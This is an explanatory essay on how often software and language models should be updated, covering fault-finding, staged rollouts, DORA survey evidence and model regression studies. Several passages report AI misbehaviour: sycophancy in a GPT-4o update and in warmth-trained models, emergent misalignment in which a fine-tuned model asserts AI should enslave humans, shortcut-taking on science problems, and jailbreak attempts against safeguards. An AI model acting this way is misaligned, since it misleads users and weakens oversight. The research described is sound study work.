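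Small steps help most clearly with finding the cause of a failure afterwards. *Conveyor* (2021), an account of Facebook's release system, gives this as a reason to deploy often, since engineers struggle to work out which change broke something when many land at once. Zeller's method is to split the changes in half, test each half, and keep splitting the half that fails. In his worked examples with eight changes, it takes five tests to find a single faulty change and seven to find a pair that fails only together. He used an extended version to trace a fault in GDB, a tool for finding errors in programs, to one change among 178,000 altered lines within a few hours.

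For a language model, the search for a faulty change can take far more work. If the changes are adjustments to training, testing half of them means training another version of the model, so a developer that had changed one thing at a time would save a good deal of work. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI instead tested many minor adjustments independently, then combined them into one updated model and evaluated that. An update that looks small to users may therefore contain many changes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said several of the changes in the April update had looked beneficial individually but may have increased sycophancy together. DORA warns software teams against regrouping small pieces of work before testing or release, because it delays the discovery of faults.

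### How long a finished fix waits

Updates also repair existing faults. If fixes go out only with scheduled releases, a finished fix waits on average half the time between releases, which is about 91 days with two releases a year and about 8 days with 24.

Delivering fixes sooner can outweigh everything in the table. Suppose the model has a flaw that affects everybody, and the developer finishes a fix during the year. The flaw lasts 83 days longer under the two-release schedule, while the lightly tested small releases cause only 5 more fault-days than the large ones. The lightly tested schedule would do less harm even if the old flaw were a tenth as severe as a typical new fault.

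The 91-day figure, however, applies only if the developer ships no fixes between releases. Until 2011, Mozilla released a major version of its Firefox browser every 12 to 18 months, with many minor versions in between for urgent fixes. It then switched to a new version every six weeks. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) used 72,114 bug reports and improvement requests to measure how long finished work waited to reach users. The median wait was 54 days under the old system and 104 days under the new one.

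The old system's minor releases explain much of this. Work that went out in them waited a median of 25 days, and counting them, the old system released about as often as the new one. The six-week releases did deliver finished work sooner than the old major versions alone.

The new system also put each version through two stabilisation stages before it reached ordinary users. A fix that arrives halfway through a six-week cycle and then spends six weeks in each stage waits 105 days, almost exactly the delay da Costa and colleagues observed. Checking a fix can therefore delay it more than the gap between releases does.

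A developer can get most of the benefit by keeping its large releases rare and shipping urgent fixes separately. In the example, an extra release adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 fault-days, plus any caused by the fix itself. OpenAI's quick change to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 was one such fix. Improvements that nobody considers urgent would still wait for the next large release, and these can easily include fixes for slow, minor harms.

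### What a staged rollout does to the sum

Google's engineers assume that every new release may contain faults, according to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). A staged rollout limits how many people those faults affect. In Google's example, if a new version that fails on 20% of requests handles only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% in a full release.

The same factor of twenty applies to the harm formula. If each release goes to 5% of users first and every fault is found at that stage, the totals in the table fall from 5.1, 10.1 and 4.7 fault-days to 0.26, 0.50 and 0.23. Lightly tested small releases with a staged rollout would then do about a tenth of the harm of carefully tested large releases that go to everyone at once. If only half the faults are found at the first stage and the rest reach all users, the totals are roughly 2.7, 5.3 and 2.5. The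 schedules rank the same way in both cases, but the choice between a staged and an immediate release matters more than the choice between 2 releases and 24.

Large releases may gain the most from a gradual rollout. While 95% of users are still on the old version, few people rely on the new one's improvements, so withdrawing it is less disruptive. If that cut the time to undo a large release from 11 days to 2, its total harm would be 0.10, less than half that of the well-tested small releases.

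Companies usually widen access in several steps. According to *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021), LinkedIn allows its internal experiments to run at 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% of users. If each step lasted one day, a fault that took four days to notice would cause the equivalent of 0.41 days with all users exposed, compared with 4 days after an immediate release to everyone. This calculation favors gradual release because it assumes that people notice the fault just as quickly when few users have it. That may be true of a fault that is obvious in every conversation, but a rare one will take longer to notice because fewer users encounter it.

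Frequent releases leave less time for each staged rollout. Google strongly advises testing only one new version on users at a time, because overlapping tests can contaminate each other's results. A team that follows this advice and releases daily can't run a week-long test. With 24 releases a year, it has about 15 days for each, which is enough for a careful rollout if no test overruns.

A developer can also spoil a rollout by changing the product partway through. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* notes that an updated feature should technically restart from the first step, though in practice companies restart only after significant changes.

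Every stage also delays improvements for the last users to receive them. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) treats the trade-off between this delay and the risk of harm as central, and describes a way to set the pace automatically within a fixed budget for harm. Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day rollout. Under the 24-release schedule, seven more days would nearly double the last users' average wait for a safety fix. A fix for a serious fault may therefore deserve a faster rollout than a new feature. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) compares rules that widen access by time, by statistical power and by risk, and a rule based on risk could set different speeds for serious fixes and new features.

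Like an A/B test, a staged rollout shows only what the developer measures. Google's engineers can compare error rates in the two groups because a failed request is easy to count. OpenAI gave its April 2025 update to a small number of users first, and the results looked good because those users seemed to like it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on staged rollouts mostly covers ordinary software judged by engagement or system performance. It adds that few formal studies have examined staged rollouts of machine-learning models when the incoming data are changing.

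## Do software teams that release more often break things less?

Software engineers who argue for frequent releases often cite surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). DevOps means combining the work of writing software with keeping it running. DORA surveyed people in software jobs every year from 2014 to 2025 except 2020, and since 2015 it has reported that the fastest teams also tend to have the most stable software. But other researchers, who studied companies' own records of releases and faults, mostly found that quality stayed about the same when releases became more frequent.

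### What DORA measures

The surveys grew out of a marketing project. The speaker in a conference talk published by IT Revolution traced them to 2011, when Alanna Brown of the software company Puppet Labs ran a small survey to find out what DevOps was. Two years later, the researchers Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim were working on a more scientific version. Kim recalls in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that putting software into live use could then take hundreds of error-prone manual steps, so companies dared to do it only once a year. The early research suggested to him that reliability required smaller and far more frequent deployments. The three researchers founded DORA as a company in 2016, and Google bought it in 2018, according to Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*.

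DORA asks people about the main application or service they work on. It now uses five measures:

- Deployment frequency is how often the team puts changes into live use.
- Change lead time is how long a finished piece of code takes to get there.
- Failed deployment recovery time is how long the team takes to restore normal service after a bad change.
- Change fail rate is the share of deployments that need an immediate fix or rollback.
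- Rework rate is the share of deployments that the team hadn't planned and made only to fix a bug that users could see.

A fault that the team catches before release doesn't count as a failure under any of these. DORA regards catching it as a sign that the release process works.

The change fail rate has never fitted well with DORA's other measures. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that in 2014 it did not correlate significantly with them, so DORA left it out of its definition of good performance. In 2015 DORA grouped deployment frequency and lead time as measures of speed, and recovery time and change fail rate as measures of stability. The best teams did well on both, and DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability was a myth. In 2023 it limited recovery time to failures caused by software changes, leaving out events such as a power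 cut at a data centre. In 2024 it moved recovery time to the speed group and added the rework rate to the stability group.

The 2024 change makes the older finding look less impressive. From 2015 to 2023, half of DORA's stability measure was recovery speed. A team that can release a new feature within an hour can usually release a fix just as quickly, so speed and stability were almost certain to correlate to some degree. The change fail rate is the relevant measure of whether frequent releases fail less often. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) describes it as strongly correlated with the other measures but also as a long-standing "outlier". Statistical tests prevented DORA from combining it with the others into a single score.

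### Failures per deployment and failures per year

A team can lower its change fail rate by dividing the same work into more deployments. In the invented example of a developer making 24 changes a year, two large releases let through 0.34 faults, a fail rate of 17%. Shipping the changes one at a time after light testing let through 1.68 faults in 24 releases, a fail rate of 7%. The second schedule would look much better in a DORA survey, although it produced about five times as many faults and twice as much harm.

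DORA's 2024 results can be used to estimate roughly how many failures real teams have in a year. DORA used cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, and found four groups. The estimates in the last column below assume two deployments a day for the elite group, two a week for the high group, two a month for the medium group and four a year for the low group. These assumptions are consistent with DORA's calculation that elite teams deploy 182 times as often as low ones.

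| Group | Share of respondents | Deploys | Change fail rate | Recovery time | Failures a year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour | 37 |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day | 21 |
| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day | 2.4 |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to six-monthly | 40% | A week to a month | 1.6 |

An elite team's deployments are an eighth as likely to fail as a low team's, but it has about 23 times as many failures a year. It still spends less total time recovering from them because it fixes each one much faster. The elite team's 37 failures a year last up to an hour each, which adds up to a day and a half at most, while the low team's 1.6 failures last a week to a month each, which adds up to between 11 and 48 days.

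So the teams that release most often probably break things more often, but for much less time. That is a good tradeoff only if no single failure can do damage that lasts after the service recovers. DORA's measures don't account for how severe a failure is or how many people it affects, so the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024 would count as one failed deployment.

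The two middle groups, which made up 57% of respondents, don't fit the pattern that DORA has reported since 2015. The high group deployed more often than the medium group but had twice its change fail rate. By the estimate above, the high group had almost nine times as many failures a year, and it had no clear advantage in recovery time.

DORA acknowledged that it had chosen to call the faster teams "high performers" and the more stable ones "medium performers". It wrote that there may be no universal answer to whether more frequent deployments or fewer failures are better, because it depends on the application and what its users expect. A photo-sharing app's users might accept more failures in return for new features, but a hospital probably wouldn't.

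DORA also maintained that speed and stability were still correlated within all four groups, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2024) found somewhat confusing. Medium teams that deploy more often than their peers could still fail less, even though medium teams as a whole are slower and more stable than high ones. DORA suggested that the medium group might benefit from shipping more often, but the survey gives little support for that advice, because the high group ships only slightly more often and fails twice as often.

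The 2024 result may not have been a fluke. DX (2024), which sells tools for measuring software teams, noted some evidence from the previous few years that quality and speed were moving more independently. The groups are not very stable, though. DORA found three in every survey before 2018, four from 2018 to 2021, three in 2022, and four in 2023 and 2024. It says its sampling and analysis may have caused some of the 2022 shifts, but it can't tell which ones.

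### Seven types of team in 2025

Nearly 5,000 people answered the 2025 survey in June and July. DORA again used cluster analysis, but this time it grouped people by eight factors, including burnout, product quality and how much friction they met in their work, and found seven types of team.

Two of the types, with 20% of respondents each, were both fast and stable. One also had low burnout and friction, while the other was about average on both. DORA cites them as evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. If the answers are accurate, they show that it is fairly common for a team to be both fast and stable.

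DORA's results don't establish that a team needs to be fast to be stable. Another 15% of respondents were on teams that DORA calls "stable and methodical". These teams released more slowly than most, had reliable systems and good products, and reported little burnout. A further 17% worked with stable systems but lost much of their effort to inefficient processes. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were therefore in stable types of team, but only a little over half of those were in the types DORA singled out as also being fast.

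The pattern is less clear among the unstable teams. One type (10% of respondents) did badly on both speed and stability. Another (11%) delivered regular updates but spent much of its time reacting to failures in ageing systems. A third (7%) had good products but slow releases and high instability. DORA cites this third type as a warning about "speed without stability", but two pages earlier describes it as having low throughput, DORA's term for speed, so it is better evidence that releasing slowly doesn't guarantee stability.

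DORA also reported that about 16% of all respondents deployed several times a day and 24% deployed less than once a month. More than a third put their change fail rate above 16%. The published charts show frequency and fail rate separately, so readers can't work out from them how often changes fail on teams that deploy daily. The seven types are also hard to compare with the previous year's four groups. RedMonk (2025) called the new approach "squishy" and warned that changes over time would be difficult to track.

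There will be no 2026 survey to compare them with. DORA announced in September 2026 that it would run no annual survey and publish no annual report that year, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still telling respondents what to do while they waited for the next survey. Circei runs a company that sells software measurement tools, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He thinks DORA's decision is defensible because a yearly survey can't keep up with AI, but he regrets losing a benchmark from an organisation with no product to sell.

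### Objections to the surveys, and DORA's replies

Critics of DORA object that it relies on people's own estimates. The 2025 survey, for example, asked roughly what percentage of changes had led to degraded service. Most people probably know whether their team deploys daily or monthly, but fewer will have counted its failures, and a team with poor monitoring may not notice some of them. Developers can also misjudge their own speed. DORA's 2025 report mentions a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

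Random errors in survey answers would mostly weaken a correlation, but a bias that affects both answers can create one. DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* gives the example of asking people whether they are smart and whether they work out often. People who think well of themselves are more likely to say yes to both, so intelligence and exercise would appear correlated even if they weren't. Similarly, someone who is proud of their team may overstate its speed and understate its failures. This bias can't explain everything DORA found, since respondents in the 2024 high group reported both frequent deployments and a 20% failure rate.

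DORA replies that precision isn't always necessary, because teams generally know how their own performance is changing. That is reasonable for a team trying to improve, but it doesn't help somebody comparing thousands of teams. DX's *Measuring via Surveys Versus Systems* offers a better defence, which is that automatic records cover only the systems a company has fully set up to produce them. A study that used only such records would probably leave out many of the worst-run teams.

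DORA doesn't publish its raw data either. A contributor to HackerNoon contrasts this with the rules of the British Polling Council, whose members must release complete data tables within two working days of publishing their research. DORA says it withholds the data to protect the people and organisations that take part. It does publish its methods and its questions, including those for 2025 in *Survey Questions*, and says other organisations have used them in their own studies. But DORA could also publish a table of change fail rates for each level of deployment frequency without naming anyone, which would let outsiders check the claim that matters most here.

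Even with perfect data, the surveys could not easily separate the effect of frequent releases from the effect of good engineering. A team with thorough automated tests can release often because each release takes little work, and it has few failures because the tests catch most faults. Speed and stability would then go together even if neither affected the other. Stability could also affect speed, since a team that has just had a bad failure may slow down, while one that rarely has trouble may feel free to speed up.

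DORA's theory is close to this. Kim wrote that frequent deployment requires automated testing, close monitoring and software that teams can change independently. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) states that particular technical and cultural practices predict how well teams deliver software. DX reports that DORA's lead researcher, Derek DeBellis, uses structural equation modelling, which checks how well a proposed network of causes fits the survey answers. The method can adjust for anything the survey measured, but it can't reliably establish which factor came first, because a different network of causes may fit the same answers equally well. DORA calls its survey "a snapshot, not a video" and advises readers to use the results as a starting point for their own experiments.

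### What happened when AI tools sped teams up

The spread of AI coding tools offers a partial test of the common-cause explanation. The tools help a team write code faster without necessarily improving its testing or release process. Teams that sped up this way should have become more stable if frequent releases alone make software stable, but not if good engineering produces both speed and stability.

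The survey results fit the second prediction better. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in the use of AI went with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In 2025, DORA compared respondents with similar traits, surroundings and ways of working, and those who used and trusted AI more now reported higher throughput but still more instability. DORA suggested that their release processes had not yet adapted to the larger number of changes. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because "there's always pressure to move faster" and stability comes second.

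AI tools could also have caused the extra failures more directly, by writing worse code. Respondents who used AI more reported better code, but this was their own opinion, and people who trust AI may view its output more favorably. The comparison therefore weakens the idea that speed improves stability, but doesn't rule it out.

DORA also found in its 2025 data that instability was associated with worse products and more burnout, however much people used AI. It found no sign that the harm was smaller among heavy users of AI, who release faster. DORA was testing a common defence of frequent failures, that they do little harm if the team can fix them quickly. The result suggests that fast recovery doesn't fully make up for failures, at least for the staff and products in the survey.

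Recent evidence is more limited. InfoQ (2026) reported that the sample calculator in DORA's 2026 report assumes, for planning purposes, that a company's change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI, adding $344,000 in costs from lost service. In data that DX published in 2026, change fail rates had become more volatile. Many organisations' rates moved by about 3 percentage points, which is large compared with the industry benchmark rate of 4%. The slowest sectors, financial services and traditional industries, reported the highest software quality. This could be because they test more strictly or because their staff have lower expectations.

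Some companies have strengthened their checks because they were changing code faster. When AI tools helped Spotify more than double the number of code changes it accepted each month, the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls, then changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back updates, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

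### Firefox before and after 2011

Comparing one company before and after it changes its release schedule is more informative than surveying different teams, because the product and most of the staff stay the same. Mozilla made such a change in 2011, when it switched Firefox to six-week releases.

In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) used Mozilla's records from 2010 and 2011 to compare Firefox versions from before and after the switch to six-week releases. They looked at how often Firefox crashed, how long it typically ran before crashing, and what proportion of bugs were found after release. Users of the six-week versions did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster. But when those versions crashed, they tended to do so sooner after the user started the browser.

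The three results don't add up to a clear gain or loss in quality. A browser that crashes after ten minutes instead of an hour interrupts its user sooner, but the user may also lose less work. The finding on bugs is also limited because Mozilla had released only a handful of six-week versions by the end of 2011. With so few to compare, a moderate increase in bugs might not have reached statistical significance.

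Khomh and colleagues returned to the question in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015), adding bugs found before release and comments from people at Mozilla, and their main results held. They attributed some of the results to the extra work of combining changes more often and to developers postponing harder bugs to later versions. If developers did postpone harder bugs, fixing times may have improved partly because the remaining bugs were easier.

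"Fixed faster" also refers only to the developers' part of the work. Da Costa and colleagues found that finished work then waited a median of 50 days longer to reach users under the six-week schedule. The total time from a bug report to a version of Firefox without the bug would have fallen only if the faster fixes saved more time than the longer wait added. The testing stages that probably lengthened the wait may also be one reason the faster schedule didn't let many more bugs through.

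Mozilla changed its testing stages along with its release schedule, so neither group of researchers could isolate the effect of frequency. Based on its six-week schedule alone, Firefox would also fall into DORA's low group for deployment frequency, so its experience indicates little about what happens when a team goes from weekly releases to several a day.

### Facebook and OANDA

Facebook and OANDA, a currency trading company, released much more often than Mozilla. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two companies put many small changes into live use every day. It found that an engineering team could grow twentyfold and its code fiftyfold without losing productivity or quality. This is striking because people on large teams working on large programs tend to get in each other's way.

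The comparison, though, was between a smaller company and a larger one, both of which released often. It suggests that a company can keep deploying frequently while it grows rapidly. It can't show whether Facebook would have had more or fewer faults with monthly releases, because the study included neither a period of monthly releases nor a similar company that released slowly.

Over four years, Facebook went from releasing its Android app every eight weeks to every week. In *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook*, Rossi, Shibley and colleagues (2016) analysed seven years of the company's data and found that release frequency did not directly affect productivity or quality. They argued that releasing more often had forced Facebook to automate more of the work. They also found that testing each version on employees and outside volunteers was critical to keeping quality up.

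Under this explanation, unlike the common-cause one, releasing more often does improve engineering, because the tighter schedule pushes a company to automate. A slow team that speeds up could end up with better tests than it would otherwise have built. But Facebook had the money and staff to respond that way. A team without them might skip tests instead, and probably nobody would write a paper about it.

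The two Facebook studies also share a point of view, since Savor, Kent Beck and Michael Stumm worked on both. Savor and Beck were Facebook employees, Stumm had co-founded OANDA, and Beck had created Extreme Programming, a method of writing software that favours small, frequent releases. Their access to internal company records made the research possible, but they also had reasons to present their companies' practices favourably, and an outsider would struggle to repeat the analysis.

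### How much the frequency itself matters

Software quality stayed roughly level when Mozilla and Facebook began releasing more often, so it is unlikely that release frequency by itself has a large effect on reliability in either direction. This suggests that most of the difference between DORA's best and worst teams comes from their engineering practices. The Firefox and Facebook studies are few and imperfect, but each followed a product through an actual change of schedule, so on this point they deserve more weight than a much larger survey taken at a single moment.

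The evidence supports the narrower claim that a well-equipped company can go from releasing every few months to every few weeks, or from every eight weeks to every week, without an obvious loss of quality. Frequent releases are therefore not necessarily careless. Whether the claim extends to language models depends largely on whether developers can test them as reliably as they test a browser or a phone app. Mozilla and Facebook both built up their checks as they sped up, so even for ordinary software, the evidence offers little reassurance to a company that doubles its release rate without changing its testing.

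## Does the evidence from software carry over to language models?

Software teams can ship often mainly because they can change one part of a program without changing the rest, their tests have clear right answers, many of their failures show up as crashes or error messages, and they can quickly restore the old version. Most of these advantages still apply when a developer changes a language model's harness, which is ordinary software, but only quick rollback clearly applies when the developer changes the weights.

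| | Harness | System prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Mostly | Separate sentences, but shared effects | No |
| Tests with a clear right answer | For the code, but not for its effect on the model's replies | Rarely | Only for some tasks, such as maths |
| Failures that show up as errors | Often | Seldom | Seldom |
| Quick rollback | Yes | Within hours | Within about a day |

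### Changing one part and leaving the rest alone

Programmers divide software into parts with separate code, so an engineer who edits the part that resizes photos doesn't expect the login page to break. A language model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its answers, aren't divided this way. The model uses largely the same weights to answer questions about medicine, code and break-ups. Training adjusts those weights to make a set of example answers more likely, and nothing confines the effect to requests that resemble the examples.

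A small update can change a model's behavior far beyond the task it targets, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to coding. The original GPT-4o never answered these maliciously, but the fine-tuned version did 20% of the time, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

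Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea. Its experiments traced four unrelated kinds of harmful training to one small set of internal patterns that the model already had. Blocking those patterns during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

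*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. It also notes that the effect appears with rank-1 adapters, which are among the smallest add-ons trained for a model's weights. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how widely it will affect the model's behavior. Changing how long or how fast the model trains is not an easy fix either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

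No sensible developer would deliberately train a chatbot on insecure code, so these experiments mostly show what is possible. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied a change closer to an everyday update in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. The training set contained only 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

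The warmer models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and were more willing to promote conspiracy theories. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from original rates of 4% to 35%. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warmer models and the originals grew to 11.9 points. But the warmer models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who checked only those tests would probably have approved the update.

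Not every change of style does this. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on curt versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. So the harm came from warmth in particular, and a developer would have struggled to predict which of the two styles would cause it.

The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any training. Errors still rose, by as much as 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of training. A prompt has one advantage over weights, which is that a developer can delete one sentence and leave the others in place. But the whole prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, so the effects of a single sentence are no easier to confine than those of a change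 to the weights.

Developers can make weight changes more like separate parts by training each one as its own adapter. But *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that merging adapters may undo the safety assumptions under which each was tested. The harness is easier to divide. Restricting which web pages an agent can open, as Anthropic did in October 2026, doesn't alter the model, though it can change what the model does next.

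### Tests without a single right answer

A regression test checks that software still does what it did before. For a website, an automated browser can click through the pages and flag anything that looks different. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) points out that this works poorly for a chatbot, because a model's answer to the same question varies between attempts. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) adds that correctness often means something different for a language model, and that small changes in the wording of a request can change the result.

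Researchers get around this partly by using questions with known answers. They call a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate, as Sheng and Lu define it, is

> questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ questions the old model got right

Suppose an old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its replacement gets 80 of those wrong but correctly answers 100 that the old model had missed, for a total of 720. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 72%, and the developer can truthfully announce an improvement. But the negative flip rate is 80 ÷ 700, or 11.4%, so about one in nine of the answers that users could rely on is now wrong. (The original definition divides by all the questions instead, which would give 8%.)

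Real updates can be more disruptive than this. Sheng and Lu gave 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 29.3%. A model that has mastered a task gets few answers right by luck, and on school-level maths problems, which both models mostly solved, the rate was only 2.6%.

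Some of the 365 losses were probably lucky guesses by the older model. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) separated luck from real change by asking each of 2,000 questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. On balance, it improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics. For Qwen, however, chance could explain the number of questions on which the newer model did worse.

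Cacioli also found that asking Llama each question only once missed 42% of the real changes, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Three attempts per question would have been fairly reliable, but that triples the number of answers each test requires, and a developer that ships every two weeks has to run the test 26 times a year.

An update that barely raises average accuracy can still change many individual answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared several pairs of models fine-tuned for the same tasks. On a test of everyday language understanding, Llama 2 was only 0.17 points more accurate than Llama 1, but it got wrong 14% of the questions Llama 1 had got right. Phi 1.5 was 37 points more accurate than Phi 1 and got wrong about 8% of the questions Phi 1 had got right. In these comparisons, updates with smaller accuracy gains tended to produce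 more of these new errors, known as negative flips.

### Whether safety improves from version to version

The evidence from safety tests is mixed. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, with three versions of each, for truthfulness, bias and the ability to recognise toxic or unsafe content. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons between one version and the next. The average change, up or down, was 8.0 points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had modified four of the five tests.

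Results for newer and larger models are more encouraging. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can be led into doing harm. Out of 719 situations, Claude Opus 4.8 was safe in 227 where Opus 4.6 had failed, and failed in seven where Opus 4.6 had been safe. For two versions of Qwen, the figures were 310 and five, out of 812 situations. If most updates were like these, frequent updates would make agents safer quite quickly.

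But Opus 4.8 did worse on another measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often models took illegitimate shortcuts to answer science problems. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took them less often, as did Claude Opus up to version 4.7, but Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than 4.7 and scored lower. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) similarly found that most model families improved steadily, but that GPT-5 had become much less restrained about giving advice, a change not apparent from its overall score.

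Small tests can easily show regressions that aren't there. An early draft of that study reported that Opus 4.7 had also become less restrained, based on four scenarios that both versions had attempted. With 30 scenarios, the results showed an improvement instead. Outsiders can also miss real regressions if they skip versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in three model families, the gap between how well AI-written code worked and how secure it was grew wider in the middle versions, at least when the models had 50 attempts at each task. Somebody who compared only the first and latest versions would have seen the gap narrow.

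Nearly all of these studies compare named models released months apart, so they provide more evidence about major releases than about the small updates in between. Outsiders can rarely test small updates because the developer usually replaces the old version.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

An exception came in 2023, when OpenAI kept two dated versions of GPT-4 available to customers at the same time. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared them on the same tasks.

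| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered after an attempt to get around the safeguards | 78% | 31% |

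OpenAI had apparently made GPT-4 safer in one respect, since the model refused far more of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but over the same three months it also stopped following some simple instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step about whether a number was prime, the June version usually gave an answer without the reasoning. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on several tasks, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

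Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in pre-training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning changes regularly. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", without either really checking. The June version's code failed mostly because it came wrapped in formatting marks, which the study at first counted as an error.

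Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the study and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This conflicts less than it seems to with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because they had left out composites with any factor below 30. More than half of ordinary composites are even, and the March version could recognise many of the easy ones. The revised study also reported results for the code without its formatting marks, and the June version did better on that measure.

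The critics were right that the study didn't show a loss of ability. But that matters less than it sounds to people who depend on the model, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves said, a change in behavior can break an application just as badly. The distinction matters even less for safety, since a chatbot that stops disagreeing with deluded users has become more dangerous even if it is still able to disagree.

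Later measurements suggest that behaviour can stay fairly steady until the provider changes something. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots for 25 days and found little drift after the first day, except in Mistral's, whose underlying system had changed. Shifts can be large when they happen. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT models in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or mania. They tested GPT-5 twice through the API, two months apart and under the same model name, and the balance between harmful and helpful replies reversed. They used only 14 opening scenarios, but a reversal is probably not just noise.

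*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) observes that none of these studies of deployed models states the smallest change it could have detected. A finding of "no drift" may therefore mean only that the drift was too small for the test to detect.

### Failures that raise no alarm

The formatting marks in GPT-4's code caused a kind of failure familiar to software teams. A program that tried to run the code would have stopped with an error, and its owner could have found the cause the same day. The change in GPT-4's answers to medical questions is more typical of language models. Its June answers differed from its March answers on 12.2% of the questions, and wrong answers looked just like right ones, so a system that monitors for crashes would not have detected the change.

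A developer can watch other signals, such as complaints, ratings and the share of conversations that an automated filter flags. These signals work best for faults that users dislike. Ibrahim's warmer models agreed with people's mistakes, and users have little reason to complain about a model that agrees with them.

Testing through the API can also miss how a model behaves in the app. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as it did through the API. If the underlying model was the same in both, as they assumed, the difference came from the system prompt and other software around it. It is encouraging that these additions can achieve so much, but it means that a developer has to test the finished product as well as the model.

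### Putting the old version back

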